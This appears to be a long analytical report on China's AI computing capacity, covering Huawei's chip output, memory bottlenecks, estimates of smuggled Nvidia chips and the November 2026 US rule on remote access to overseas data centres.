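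There is no public evidence that Huawei has built a SuperCluster. It first showed a SuperPoD in China at a Shanghai conference in July 2026. Zhou and She (2026), in *From chips to systems*, report that the system had 1,024 chips, an eighth of a full SuperPoD and a five-hundredth of a SuperCluster. They also found that most comparable systems now in use in China link fewer than 100 chips.

A complete SuperCluster could take most or all of a year's output of 950DTs at the rate 快科技 reports. It would also need more than 900 MW if each 950DT requires about 1.8 kilowatts, as Epoch AI's projection for the next Horinger building implies. That is over four times the capacity running at the VNET campus. Huawei has announced a successor with more than a million chips for the end of 2027.

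Other plans are less specific. In August 2026, the energy company Envision (2026) opened what it calls the world's largest single AI data centre building, on an Ulanqab campus designed for more than 2 gigawatts. The same month, Inner Mongolia signed agreements for 12 more computing projects worth about $27 billion, according to The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects*. Neither a campus's design power nor an agreement's value shows how many chips will be installed.

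### Are there large Nvidia-based sites?

The biggest known plan for Nvidia chips inside China dates from 2025, when local authorities authorized data centres in the western regions of Xinjiang and Qinghai. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*, which relays a Bloomberg investigation, reports plans for 39 sites with more than 115,000 H100s and H200s in total. US rules barred shipments of these chips to China. The plans group about 80,500 of the chips together, and a single site with all of those would roughly match Horinger. All 39 sites together would have less than half of Colossus 1's computing power.

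These are planning figures, and an approved building is weak evidence that anyone obtained the chips. Cottier and Bye didn't find an Nvidia-based site clearly larger than Horinger. Their search was broad but not exhaustive, and a company with chips it wasn't supposed to have would have good reason to hide them. If ByteDance does use the VNET campus, some of the chips there could also be Nvidia's.

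### Why is the capacity so scattered?

Most Chinese computing power is in much smaller sites. Everlyn and colleagues tracked more than 1,000 data centres with a total capacity of over 24 GW. The average is therefore less than 24 MW, about a third of the capacity of a single AI building at Horinger. The total covers all kinds of data centres, including those without AI chips.

Part of the reason is that American data centre companies developed by building huge campuses for a handful of giant tenants, while China's industry developed around many small customers. Chinese state telecom carriers held most of the market in the 2010s and still own a third of the capacity. Even ByteDance, which occupies about a fifth of the national capacity, doesn't have its computing power in one place. It rents nearly all of that capacity from a range of landlords. VNET and GDS, the two listed in the United States,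 won barely a third of the orders that ByteDance and Alibaba placed between 2024 and September 2026.

Government policy also spread construction across the country. A Chinese government-affiliated institute counted more than 250 AI data centres built or announced by mid-2024, in every region, according to Strider, an intelligence company, and SCSP, a Washington think tank (2025). Reuters' *Major China AI Data Center Built Without Nividia Chips* (2025) describes one of the smaller projects, a $390 million centre in Qinghai that China Unicom filled with chips from Alibaba and other Chinese companies.

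The national "Eastern Data, Western Compute" programme steers new construction inland. The Star's *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities* (2026) cites space and cheap green energy as the attractions. The programme concentrates capacity, but in several hubs that each serve particular cities. Ulanqab serves Beijing and Tianjin, for instance, and Guizhou serves Guangzhou. An Alibaba Cloud manager told Caixin Global (2026) that training is moving west for cheap energy while inference moves east to be near users, and that clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips now go to places like Ulanqab.

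Even Ulanqab's capacity was divided among 84 projects by the end of 2025. Data services there used 4 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in the first half of 2026, an average of about 920 MW across the whole city, including cooling. The computing equipment at Colossus 2 alone has a capacity of 1,246 MW.

Official statistics are similar. According to China Daily, the data centre parks of Hohhot and Ulanqab together had 273,000 petaflops of AI computing power in May 2026. If that refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 276,000 H100s, the same as Colossus 1. Epoch AI's figures for Horinger and the VNET campus that month add up to 164,000, or 60% of the total. That seems a large share for two sites among so many, especially as Alibaba Cloud operates nearly half of Ulanqab's data centres. Either Epoch AI's figure for VNET is too high or the official total is incomplete.

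The national totals are also uncertain. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites an official figure of 788,000 petaflops for June 2025 and a forecast of 1,037,000 for the end of the year. China Daily puts Inner Mongolia's 297,000 petaflops at about a seventh of the country's total, which implies a total of around 2 million in May 2026. Capacity may have grown very fast, or the two sources may count different things.

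### How much of it is idle?

Everlyn and colleagues describe high vacancy in Chinese data centres alongside a shortage of AI capacity. Both can be true because vacancy refers to unused space. An empty rack contains no chips, and a building designed for ordinary servers may lack the power and cooling that AI chips need. The 76% occupancy at Horinger means that about a quarter of the district's racks were not in use. If Huawei had chips to spare, it could add them there without a new building.

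Much less is known about how many installed chips are unused. The Shenzhen project reports that 92% of its cluster is in use, but this is one project's own figure, from a wealthy city with many technology companies. A remote centre with older chips could be much emptier. But demand for new chips exceeds what Huawei can make, so large numbers of recent Ascends are unlikely to be idle for lack of customers.

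## How much Nvidia computing power can Chinese developers still reach?

Chinese developers have three main routes to Nvidia's AI chips: importing H200s under a US licence, buying smuggled chips, and renting chips located outside China. In early December 2026, Beijing was blocking the H200 imports and Washington had just restricted the overseas rentals. Smuggling may be as large as either of the other routes, but public evidence on its size is limited.

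| Channel | H100-equivalents | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed H200s | About 600,000 waiting in Hong Kong in November | Beijing withheld approval, and Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| Smuggled chips | 0.9–1.9 million, if SemiAnalysis is right | Illegal under US rules, and suppliers have become more cautious |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.0–1.7 million | Suppliers need a US licence above a low threshold |

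### Importing H200s with a licence

The H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100. Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, presumed that it would refuse any application to send one to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with a case-by-case decision for chips with memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second and total processing performance under 21,000.

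US export rules measure a chip's speed by its total processing performance, or TPP. This is the chip's rated speed in trillions of dense operations per second, multiplied by the bits in each number, in whichever format gives the highest result. An H100 or H200 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. A B300 scores highest in 4-bit arithmetic, at about 15,000 × 4, or 60,000. The H200 therefore qualifies, and the B300 is far over the limit.

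Several conditions are meant to protect American buyers. The exporter has to show that sales to China won't delay any American order or take factory capacity away from chips for the United States. For any one chip model, China and Macau together can receive at most half as much computing power as American customers have received. An independent American laboratory has to test every shipment in the United States. The more lenient treatment covers only exports from the United States, so an H200 made in Taiwan has to pass through America before going to China.

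Other conditions bar military users from access and require the exporter to give BIS a list of any Chinese companies that will rent the chips remotely. If the buyer is a cloud company, it and its customers need BIS's permission to share the weights (the trained parameters) of models trained on the chips with anyone the licence doesn't name. Many Chinese developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and they would apparently need permission to do that with a model trained on rented H200s.

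*Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that Nvidia received some licences but has confirmed that it stopped shipping H200s to China. It also cites a November 5 Reuters story that Beijing had withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the remaining barrier was on the Chinese side. Beijing has been urging companies to buy Chinese chips instead.

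Those 600,000 chips have more than seven times the computing power of Huawei's Horinger site, and almost 90% of the combined rated power of all the Ascend 910Cs that Cottier and Bye think Huawei had sold by the end of March. In one cluster, they could perform about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days at 35% utilization. That cluster would need nearly 900 MW of IT power, judging by what Colossus 1 uses per chip, and no known site in China has that much in operation. But because the chips already exist, operators could start using them as fast as they could find room for them if Beijing changed its mind.

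The researcher Erich Grunewald had forecast that China would acquire computing power equivalent to 320,000 B300s in 2026, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. He expected about 60% of it to come from licensed H200s and about 25% from Huawei Ascends. The rest would come from smuggled chips and from Ascends that foreign factories had made illegally.

The 60% equals about 490,000 H200s. More than that number were waiting in Hong Kong, so supply wasn't the problem. If none of them reached mainland China and the rest of the forecast was right, China's total for the year would be about 128,000 B300-equivalents, below the bottom of Grunewald's range. The total could be higher, since some H200s may have entered earlier in the year, and Huawei or the smugglers may have delivered more than Grunewald expected.

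Nvidia had 55% of the Chinese AI chip market in 2025, according to Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, an independent Chinese advisory firm. Wang told Kok and colleagues that Chinese chipmakers would have "a huge gap to fill" if Nvidia stopped supplying both the H200 and the H20, a weaker chip it designed for China. How much of that gap they can fill depends largely on memory and chipmaking tools, which the United States also restricts. Chinese buyers can't easily fall back on Nvidia's weaker cards either. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported on November 9 that cards that comply with US rules were also running short.

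### How many chips have smugglers brought in?

The largest public estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, which sells data on the chip industry. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reported on December 4 that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. The number of chips this represents depends on how much power each one needs. The table assumes the averages at two American sites, and shows how the number changes if the 1.5 GW includes cooling and other overheads.

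| Assumed mix of chips | IT power per chip | Chips, if 1.5 GW is all IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents, if overheads add 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like Colossus 1 (mostly H100s) | 1.5 kW | 1,010,000 | 1.2 million | 0.9 million |
| Like Abilene (B200s and B300s) | 2.1 kW | 730,000 | 1.9 million | 1.4 million |

It matters a great deal whether the claim is true, because even the lowest of these figures is 11 times Horinger's computing power, and the highest exceeds that of Colossus 2.

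The gap between Chinese and Taiwanese trade statistics gives an idea of how much server equipment reaches China indirectly. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China, mainly because the two governments record shipments through third countries differently. When a Taiwanese server goes to Malaysia and then on to China, Taiwan lists it as an export to Malaysia, while China lists it as an import from Taiwan.

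Nanos and colleagues acknowledge that indirect shipping isn't necessarily illegal and that the customs category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. But they note that the servers that came through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, roughly the price of a server with eight advanced Nvidia chips and far more than that of an ordinary one. The average rose steeply in 2026 and was higher than for servers going to the United States.

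This is good evidence that many AI servers took that route, but weaker evidence of how many were illegal, because a server's price doesn't identify the chip inside. Any licensed H200 servers that came through the United States would also have raised the value of imports that China records as Taiwanese.

The trade figures also fall well short of 1.5 GW. Nanos and colleagues put the trade visible in public statistics at about $11 billion or more for 2026. At $400,000 per server, with eight chips each, that would buy about 220,000 chips, which would need 330 to 450 MW. Even if all those servers broke US rules, they would account for less than a third of the claimed total.

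The rest has to come from earlier years or from SemiAnalysis's private data. The firm tracks how many chips leave the factories and consistently finds fewer in the data centres it can locate outside China. That is a reasonable way to look for smuggling, but the difference also includes chips in transit, in storage or in unreported data centres. Clients pay for the full data, so outsiders can't easily check how the firm allows for those chips.

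This many smuggled chips would fill about nine sites the size of Horinger, and Cottier and Bye found no Nvidia-based site clearly larger than that one. The biggest known plan for restricted chips, the 39 data centres in western China, called for 115,000 of them, or about 170 MW. But an extra 1.5 GW could go unnoticed fairly easily among the 24 GW of scattered sites that Everlyn and colleagues tracked, if buyers kept their clusters small. Smuggling would then add a lot to China's total computing power without giving any one developer enough chips for a very large run.

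Grunewald's 2026 forecast was far lower, with about 120,000 H100-equivalents from smuggling, including Ascends made illegally abroad. SemiAnalysis's figure covers a different period, but even several years at Grunewald's rate wouldn't add up to a million. Trade statistics for 2026 suggest Grunewald's figure was too low, but they don't come close to confirming SemiAnalysis's.

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia, and US officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to the official account in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents and Singapore police inspected the company's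 sites and interviewed Alice Huang, the Chinese businesswoman who used to run it. The Justice Department then took over the criminal side of the case.

Singapore has confirmed that it investigated possible false declarations about servers sent through the country to Malaysia. Neither government has announced a finding that Megaspeed broke the law. The American statement, from November 16, 2026, refers only to criminal conduct that "may have occurred". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. He resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to Alice Huang, and Nvidia reinstated him on November 23.

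According to a headline that ran with The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, those ties made possible more than $7 billion in Nvidia sales to China. That would be about 140,000 chips at the server price above. But "sales to China" could include chips in Malaysia that serve Chinese customers over the internet. This was legal until November 2026, so the $7 billion is not an estimate of smuggling.

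Smuggled chips were getting expensive even before the new rule. In early November, Downing reported that the black-market price of a B300 rack had jumped to $2.8 million. The increase shows that buyers wanted more chips than smugglers could deliver, but it is weak evidence of how many had already arrived.

### Why could Chinese companies rent what they couldn't buy?

In 2009 and again in 2014, BIS advised that providing computing capacity over a network doesn't count as an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A developer in Beijing can run a job on a chip in Malaysia without anything physical crossing a border, so rules about where chips may be shipped didn't apply to the developer.

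Since November 2023, a company headquartered in China has needed a US licence to buy advanced chips anywhere in the world. Exporters began to doubt that this requirement still applied after May 2025, when the Trump administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration had introduced that January. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed on May 31 that it did. The guidance also let legitimate data centres keep using their existing chips until further notice.

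ByteDance would need a licence to ship its own B300s to Malaysia, and BIS would probably refuse it, but a Malaysian company could buy the same chips and rent them all to ByteDance.

Wang estimates that Chinese firms get about 30% of their AI computing power from data centres abroad. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected that these data centres would provide computing power equal to about one million H100s at the end of 2026 and 2.8 million a year later. Kok and colleagues report both figures. If one million is 30% of the total, Chinese firms would have about 3.3 million H100-equivalents in all.

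A December 2026 estimate of 670,000 B300-equivalents equals 1.7 million H100-equivalents, compared with the think tank's million. The think tank's growth projection would put overseas capacity at 1.7 million only around the middle of 2027. One estimate may include chips that a landlord has promised but not yet installed, or data centres inside the United States. The gap may also reflect how little Chinese tenants and their landlords disclose. It seems safe to say that the total was at least several hundred thousand H100-equivalents, and it was probably more than a million.

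One site could provide much of this computing power. Grunewald expected the largest cluster shared by ByteDance and the American cloud company Oracle, in Southeast Asia, to reach perhaps 250,000 B300-equivalents in the summer of 2026. That is about 630,000 H100-equivalents, five times Epoch AI's estimate for the VNET campus in Ulanqab. The forecast was rough, and ByteDance may not have been able to use the whole site for training. If it could, a 90-day run at 35% utilization could have reached about 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP. No cluster known to be running inside China comes near that. For a developer that wanted to train at the scale of the largest American companies, renting therefore mattered more than its 30% share suggests.

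Nvidia itself had begun to limit how much its overseas cloud partners could sell to Chinese customers. According to Downing, it told them that at least 51% of their business had to come from outside China. Chinese companies were already scrambling for overseas capacity by then.

### What changed on November 19, 2026?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a new rule in mid-November, and it took effect on November 19. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. (The Trump administration now calls AI "super intelligence" in its regulations.) *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

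The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) controls the chips that go into a data centre, rather than redefining renting as an export. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced AI chip needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to certain companies. The rule covers companies that have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or Cuba. A Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba therefore counts as Chinese.

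Morrison Foerster's legal guide to the rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains that "significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. About 760 H100s, at 15,800 TPP each, reach this limit, as do about 200 B300s, which fill fewer than three racks of 72. The limit is tighter for the newer B300 because TPP fully counts 4-bit speed, even if the customer trains in 16-bit arithmetic.

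This is very little for a large training run. A customer with 760 H100s could perform about 2 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days at 35% utilization, less than two thirds of the compute used to pre-train Beam. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in the same time would require nearly 50 times as many chips. The limit allows research and small models, but a developer would need a licensed supplier to train anything close to the frontier.

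The limit applies to the combined computing power of "linked data centres", meaning sites whose networks let them share resources, balance work and copy data as one system. An operator therefore can't get around it just by dividing the chips among several buildings. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider whether BIS would count them together, and whether to separate the chips that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

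Unconnected sites would still count separately, so a Chinese developer might rent 700 H100s in each of 50 such data centres and have 35,000 in total. Those chips would be of little use for pre-training one large model because they couldn't exchange gradients quickly enough, and connecting the sites well enough to do so would probably make them count as linked. The chips would be more useful for serving customers, running small experiments or generating attempts for reinforcement learning.

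The rule also covers changes of use. If a Malaysian company bought 10,000 B300s for local customers and a year later rented 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer, the company or another party to the change would need a licence at that point. Those 1,000 chips total 60 million TPP, five times the limit. The rule also applies to American chips built into foreign servers, because it lacks the exemption that many US export rules give foreign products with only a small share of American content.

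BIS will consider licence applications case by case, whereas it starts from a presumption of refusal for Chinese companies that want to own chips abroad. How much computing power Chinese developers lose will therefore depend partly on how many licences BIS grants.

Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. An application still pending on that date doesn't count, so they also depend on how quickly BIS decides. Those that continue without a licence "face future export restrictions", which could cut them off from new American chips. That threat is serious for a company that plans to keep buying Nvidia's latest chips, but weaker for an operator that already has all the chips it wants.

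Commercial recommender systems, which choose what people see on shopping sites and social media, don't need a licence. This matters most for ByteDance, whose products depend on recommendations. It also makes the licence rules difficult for BIS to enforce, because a company can switch the same chips from recommending videos to training a language model.

The rule also now requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion, regardless of who will use them. Companies with American headquarters are exempt from this requirement if the supplier reports the shipments. Oracle could therefore still send chips to its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but it would need one if it knew that the chips would give ByteDance more than 12,000,000 TPP.

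The rule also tightens checks on foreign factories that make chips for Chinese designers and formally abolishes the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and how BIS adds up linked sites to be key issues.

### What has happened since?

Suppliers and lenders reacted before BIS had time to enforce the rule. By November 17, Nvidia had warned customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*). Operators may also have to worry about earlier data centre projects that gave Chinese companies remote access, because the rule contains what Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable" claims by BIS about the legality of those projects.

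Nanos and colleagues cite a report by the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries on the BIS list. Dell and Super Micro, two American server makers, have reportedly told customers there that they can't deliver servers already on order. Some data centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips. These reports are second-hand, but Benjamin Ho, an analyst at the Malaysian bank Maybank, told Kok and colleagues that at least two of Nvidia's server partners had suspended deliveries in the region.

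Bankers have paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance. At the server price SemiAnalysis calculated, the loan would pay for fewer than 10,000 chips, a tiny part of what Chinese firms rent abroad. But data centre companies usually have to borrow before they can build, so if other lenders also hold back, they could stop much larger projects.

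Chinese companies are warning investors about delays. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said on November 18 that less access to advanced computing power could make a future version of its Hunyuan model take longer to develop. "It sets everyone back in China," he added. A day later, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its long-term target for data centre expansion. Neither company has said it has cancelled a training run, and both have an interest in blaming future delays on Washington.

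Ho expects model development to slow significantly, with the worst effects still to come, and expects Chinese companies to compete harder for chips at home. Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba invested early in their own data centres and hardware, which should help them. Start-ups such as Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, and MiniMax are more exposed because they would have to rent computing power from those rivals.

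### Will the restrictions hold?

The clearest gap is inside the United States. The rule controls exports, so it doesn't cover chips that stay in America. Nanos and colleagues point out that it isn't illegal for Chinese companies to build data centres there and use them from abroad. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department has allowed Chinese companies to use Nvidia chips on American soil under both Biden and Trump. It is not clear how many of these chips they use.

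This route has risks for a Chinese developer. The American government could inspect or close a data centre on its own territory much more easily than one in Malaysia. The developer would also compete for space with OpenAI, Anthropic and others that are renting as much as they can. Congress may also extend export controls to remote access. The House of Representatives has passed a bill by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, that would do so, but the Senate has yet to act on it. Other proposals would let Congress review chip sales to China or require the Commerce Department to track where chips go.

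The new rule will probably work against very large overseas clusters, which are hard to hide because they cost billions of dollars, depend on a few suppliers and occupy buildings that satellites can see. A data center owner that hides a Chinese tenant risks losing its future supply of chips, which is probably worth more than the tenant would pay. BIS has also threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter controls on their own chip purchases. Suppliers stopped deliveries within days, which suggests they take the risk seriously.

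Identifying the user is harder. A developer can rent through a company whose Chinese ownership is difficult to trace, and a data centre's operator can't always tell what its customers are computing, or for whom. BIS would have to investigate this in several countries. In the Megaspeed case, BIS had physical chips to look for and help from Singapore's police, but more than two years after the investigation began, there is no public result. Remote use leaves less evidence than smuggling, and if SemiAnalysis's smuggling estimate is even half right, BIS has already failed to stop hundreds of thousands of chips from crossing borders.

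The administration may also decide not to use the rule fully. President Trump left for Asia the day it came out, expecting to meet Xi Jinping for the third time in 2026. When reporters asked why the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict sales to Megaspeed, Trump suggested Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, might have wanted to avoid a "blow up" with China. "We're having a very good relationship with China right now," Trump said, according to ABC News. Because licensing is case by case, Washington can offer access to rented chips as part of a trade deal without changing the rule.

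The projection of 2.8 million H100-equivalents abroad by the end of 2027 now looks much too high unless BIS grants many licences, because most of the projected growth depended on new chips. Chinese companies can legally keep using many of the chips already installed abroad until February 17. How many they lose access to after that depends on which operators obtain licences and which decide they can do without new American chips.

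## How many AI chips can China make?

If Chinese developers lose access to Nvidia's chips, they will depend on what Chinese companies can produce. Huawei makes most of China's AI chips, and Epoch AI estimates that it will produce 1.5 million in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Those chips have the combined rated speed of 880,000 H100s, which is less than OpenAI's Abilene site already has. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce the equivalent of 23 million H100s that year. These estimates predate the faster chip roadmap Huawei announced in September and the November changes in US rules, but neither makes much difference to Huawei's output in 2026.

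### What goes into an AI chip?

An AI chip is a package of several pieces of silicon from different factories. A foundry prints the processor's circuits on a silicon wafer and cuts the wafer into rectangles called dies. China's leading foundry is SMIC, and the world's leader is TSMC in Taiwan. A memory maker stacks eight or more thin memory dies to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds data to the processor. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is the main Chinese producer, while South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung lead the world market. A packaging company then mounts the processor dies and memory stacks side by side on a base with very fine wiring.

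Each Huawei Ascend 910C needs two processor dies and eight 16-gigabyte stacks of HBM, so a shortage of either limits production. Packaging is the least likely bottleneck, because Chinese companies such as JCET and Tongfu have packaged chips for foreign customers for decades. Epoch AI assumes that a fifth of Huawei's packages fail, which raises costs but isn't the main limit on how many chips Huawei can make.

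Huawei has relied heavily on foreign suppliers for the other two parts. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), a SemiAnalysis study, estimates that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million processor dies from TSMC in violation of US export controls, and that China acquired 13 million foreign HBM stacks. The United States announced limits on HBM sales to China on December 2, 2024, but exporters had until December 31 to comply fully, and Samsung shipped 7 million stacks in that time. The full 13 million would be enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs. Epoch AI thinks Huawei entered 2026 with only enough stacks left for 280,000 910Cs and will use them up during the year.

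### Which chips is Huawei making in 2026?

Epoch AI bases its estimate on the memory available to Huawei, because each type of chip uses a different kind of memory. The last column uses Epoch AI's H100 ratings, which are the same for both versions of the 950.

| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
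| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM stockpile, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Half of these chips are 950PRs, which have no HBM. The 950PR has the same processor as the 950DT, the version meant for training, but its memory is probably similar to the kind used in phones and delivers only 1.6 terabytes per second instead of 4. Huawei designed the 950PR mainly for the stage of inference in which a model reads a user's prompt, which needs a lot of arithmetic and relatively little memory traffic.

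In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei would make fewer chips in 2026 because it was running out of foreign HBM. They mentioned slower memory as an alternative but thought it unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei used the slower memory and raised its total output. But the prediction looks roughly right for chips with HBM, whose output falls from about 800,000 in 2025 to 750,000 in 2026.

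Those 750,000 chips have the computing power of about 490,000 H100s, slightly more than Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin. Running in a single cluster at 35% utilization with no lost time, they could perform about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. One year of Huawei's production could therefore support a very large training run, but only if one developer got nearly all of it.

The total of 1.5 million matches a Wall Street Journal report on how many chips Huawei expects to ship, though both figures could be based on the company's own targets. The evidence for the smuggling figures is much weaker. Epoch AI inferred them from unusually high revenue at two Samsung memory distributors, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte, and calls the result highly speculative. If no HBM was smuggled in 2025 or 2026, Huawei's total would fall by about 230,000 chips.

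### Why is memory the bottleneck?

CXMT makes a lot of ordinary memory but started making HBM late. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's estimates that CXMT devotes 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025, 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Huawei gets 75% of this HBM in 2026 and 65% in 2028, as other Chinese chip designers take more. XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT, and Huawei gets all of it.

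The result depends heavily on assumptions about timing. Epoch AI assumes that the wafer figures are rates reached only at the end of each year, and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. Together, these assumptions cut the estimate of how many 950DTs Huawei could make with Chinese HBM in 2026 from almost a million to 240,000.

Recent news supports the more cautious figure. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported in August that CXMT had begun making small quantities of HBM3E, the generation of memory used in Nvidia's B300. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* calls this "risk production", meaning early batches made before the process is proven, and says mass production could follow in 2027.

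On October 28, *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that CXMT's HBM3E yield, the share of output that is usable, was only 20–30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. CXMT expected to start limited production within two months. In tests, its HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3, but that might be enough for the 950DT, which needs HBM3-class memory. If CXMT matched SK Hynix's yield, it would get almost three times as much usable HBM from the same wafers.

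A manufacturer would normally improve such a poor yield before selling the product. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) attributes CXMT's decision not to wait to China's memory shortage and limits on importing equipment. Popa reports that HBM from unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price. In September, Huawei and three other Chinese designers raised their AI chip prices by 20–50% as memory costs rose.

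These reports also give reason to question the 240,000 chips in Epoch AI's estimate. If CXMT's HBM3E reaches limited production only at the end of 2026, almost all the Chinese HBM in this year's 950DTs must come from earlier products. There is little public evidence of how much of that earlier HBM CXMT has made.

### How much could Huawei make by 2030?

Epoch AI's main projection asks what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone, once the foreign stockpile is gone.

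| Scenario | Huawei's output, H100-equivalents | Compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, all memory sources | 880,000 | Under 4% |
| 2026, Chinese HBM only | About 120,000 | 0.5% |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | Just under 1 million | About 1% |
| 2028, with ten times as much smuggled HBM | 11 million | About 11% |
| 2030, optimistic growth in Chinese HBM | 12–18 million | 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

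The chips Huawei could make in 2028 with Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would have less total computing power than Colossus 2 has today. Epoch AI's estimates have wide ranges, but even at the extremes, Nvidia's output is more than 20 times as large.

This projection somewhat underestimates what China can make without foreign memory, because it excludes chips without HBM. Adding the 950PRs would raise the 2026 figure from 120,000 to about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 2% of Nvidia's output. Huawei now plans a 960PR for 2027, which may also use slower memory. Such chips would help serve customers, which could free some HBM chips for training.

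Epoch AI calls the HBM smuggling scenario implausible. The smuggled memory would cost over $40 billion at $15 per gigabyte and equal about 13 times China's entire stockpile from 2024. Smuggling a smaller amount, equal to what Huawei gets from CXMT and XMC, would raise Huawei's 2028 output to only about 2% of Nvidia's.

The 2030 scenario assumes that Chinese companies process 2 million memory wafers a month, well above the 1.4 million in some forecasts, and use 30% of them for HBM. That would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as expected at the end of 2026. Epoch AI calls this calculation much rougher than the others, partly because it had to guess the specifications of a chip that Huawei hasn't described. If the scenario came true, Huawei would make 8 to 12 Colossus 2s' worth of computing power in one year. China could then build clusters the size of today's largest American ones, though American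 companies would have had four more years to build bigger ones.

### Why does chip speed matter more by 2028?

When memory limits production, a company's total computing power equals its supply of usable HBM multiplied by its chips' computing power per gigabyte of HBM, so Nvidia's overall lead over Huawei is the product of its leads in each. The table compares the two companies, assuming Huawei uses only Chinese HBM.

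| Nvidia's lead | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Computing power per gigabyte | 2.7× | 9× |
| Total computing power | About 200× | About 100× |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71× | 32× |

Chinese HBM production grows quickly in this projection, but Nvidia's chips improve so much that the total gap only halves. If Nvidia's lead per gigabyte stayed at 2.7×, the gap in 2028 would be about 30×. The gap in memory bandwidth is smaller in both years, so Huawei looks more competitive in work that depends on it, such as generating text for reinforcement learning.

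Part of the widening comes from Huawei's design choices. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* lists the Ascend 960 at twice the 8-bit speed of the 950DT, with 288 GB of memory. Epoch AI thinks this year's 950DTs have 96 GB, so the 960 would have three times the memory for twice the speed. Huawei could put less memory in each chip, but it would then need more processor dies to use the same amount of HBM, and SMIC's capacity might limit production.

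Nvidia's figures are also uncertain, because most of its 2028 output in the model is Rubin Ultra, a chip whose reported memory ranges from 192 GB to a terabyte. Epoch AI assumes 256 GB. If the chip has more than that, Nvidia's lead per gigabyte would be smaller.

### How good are SMIC's processors?

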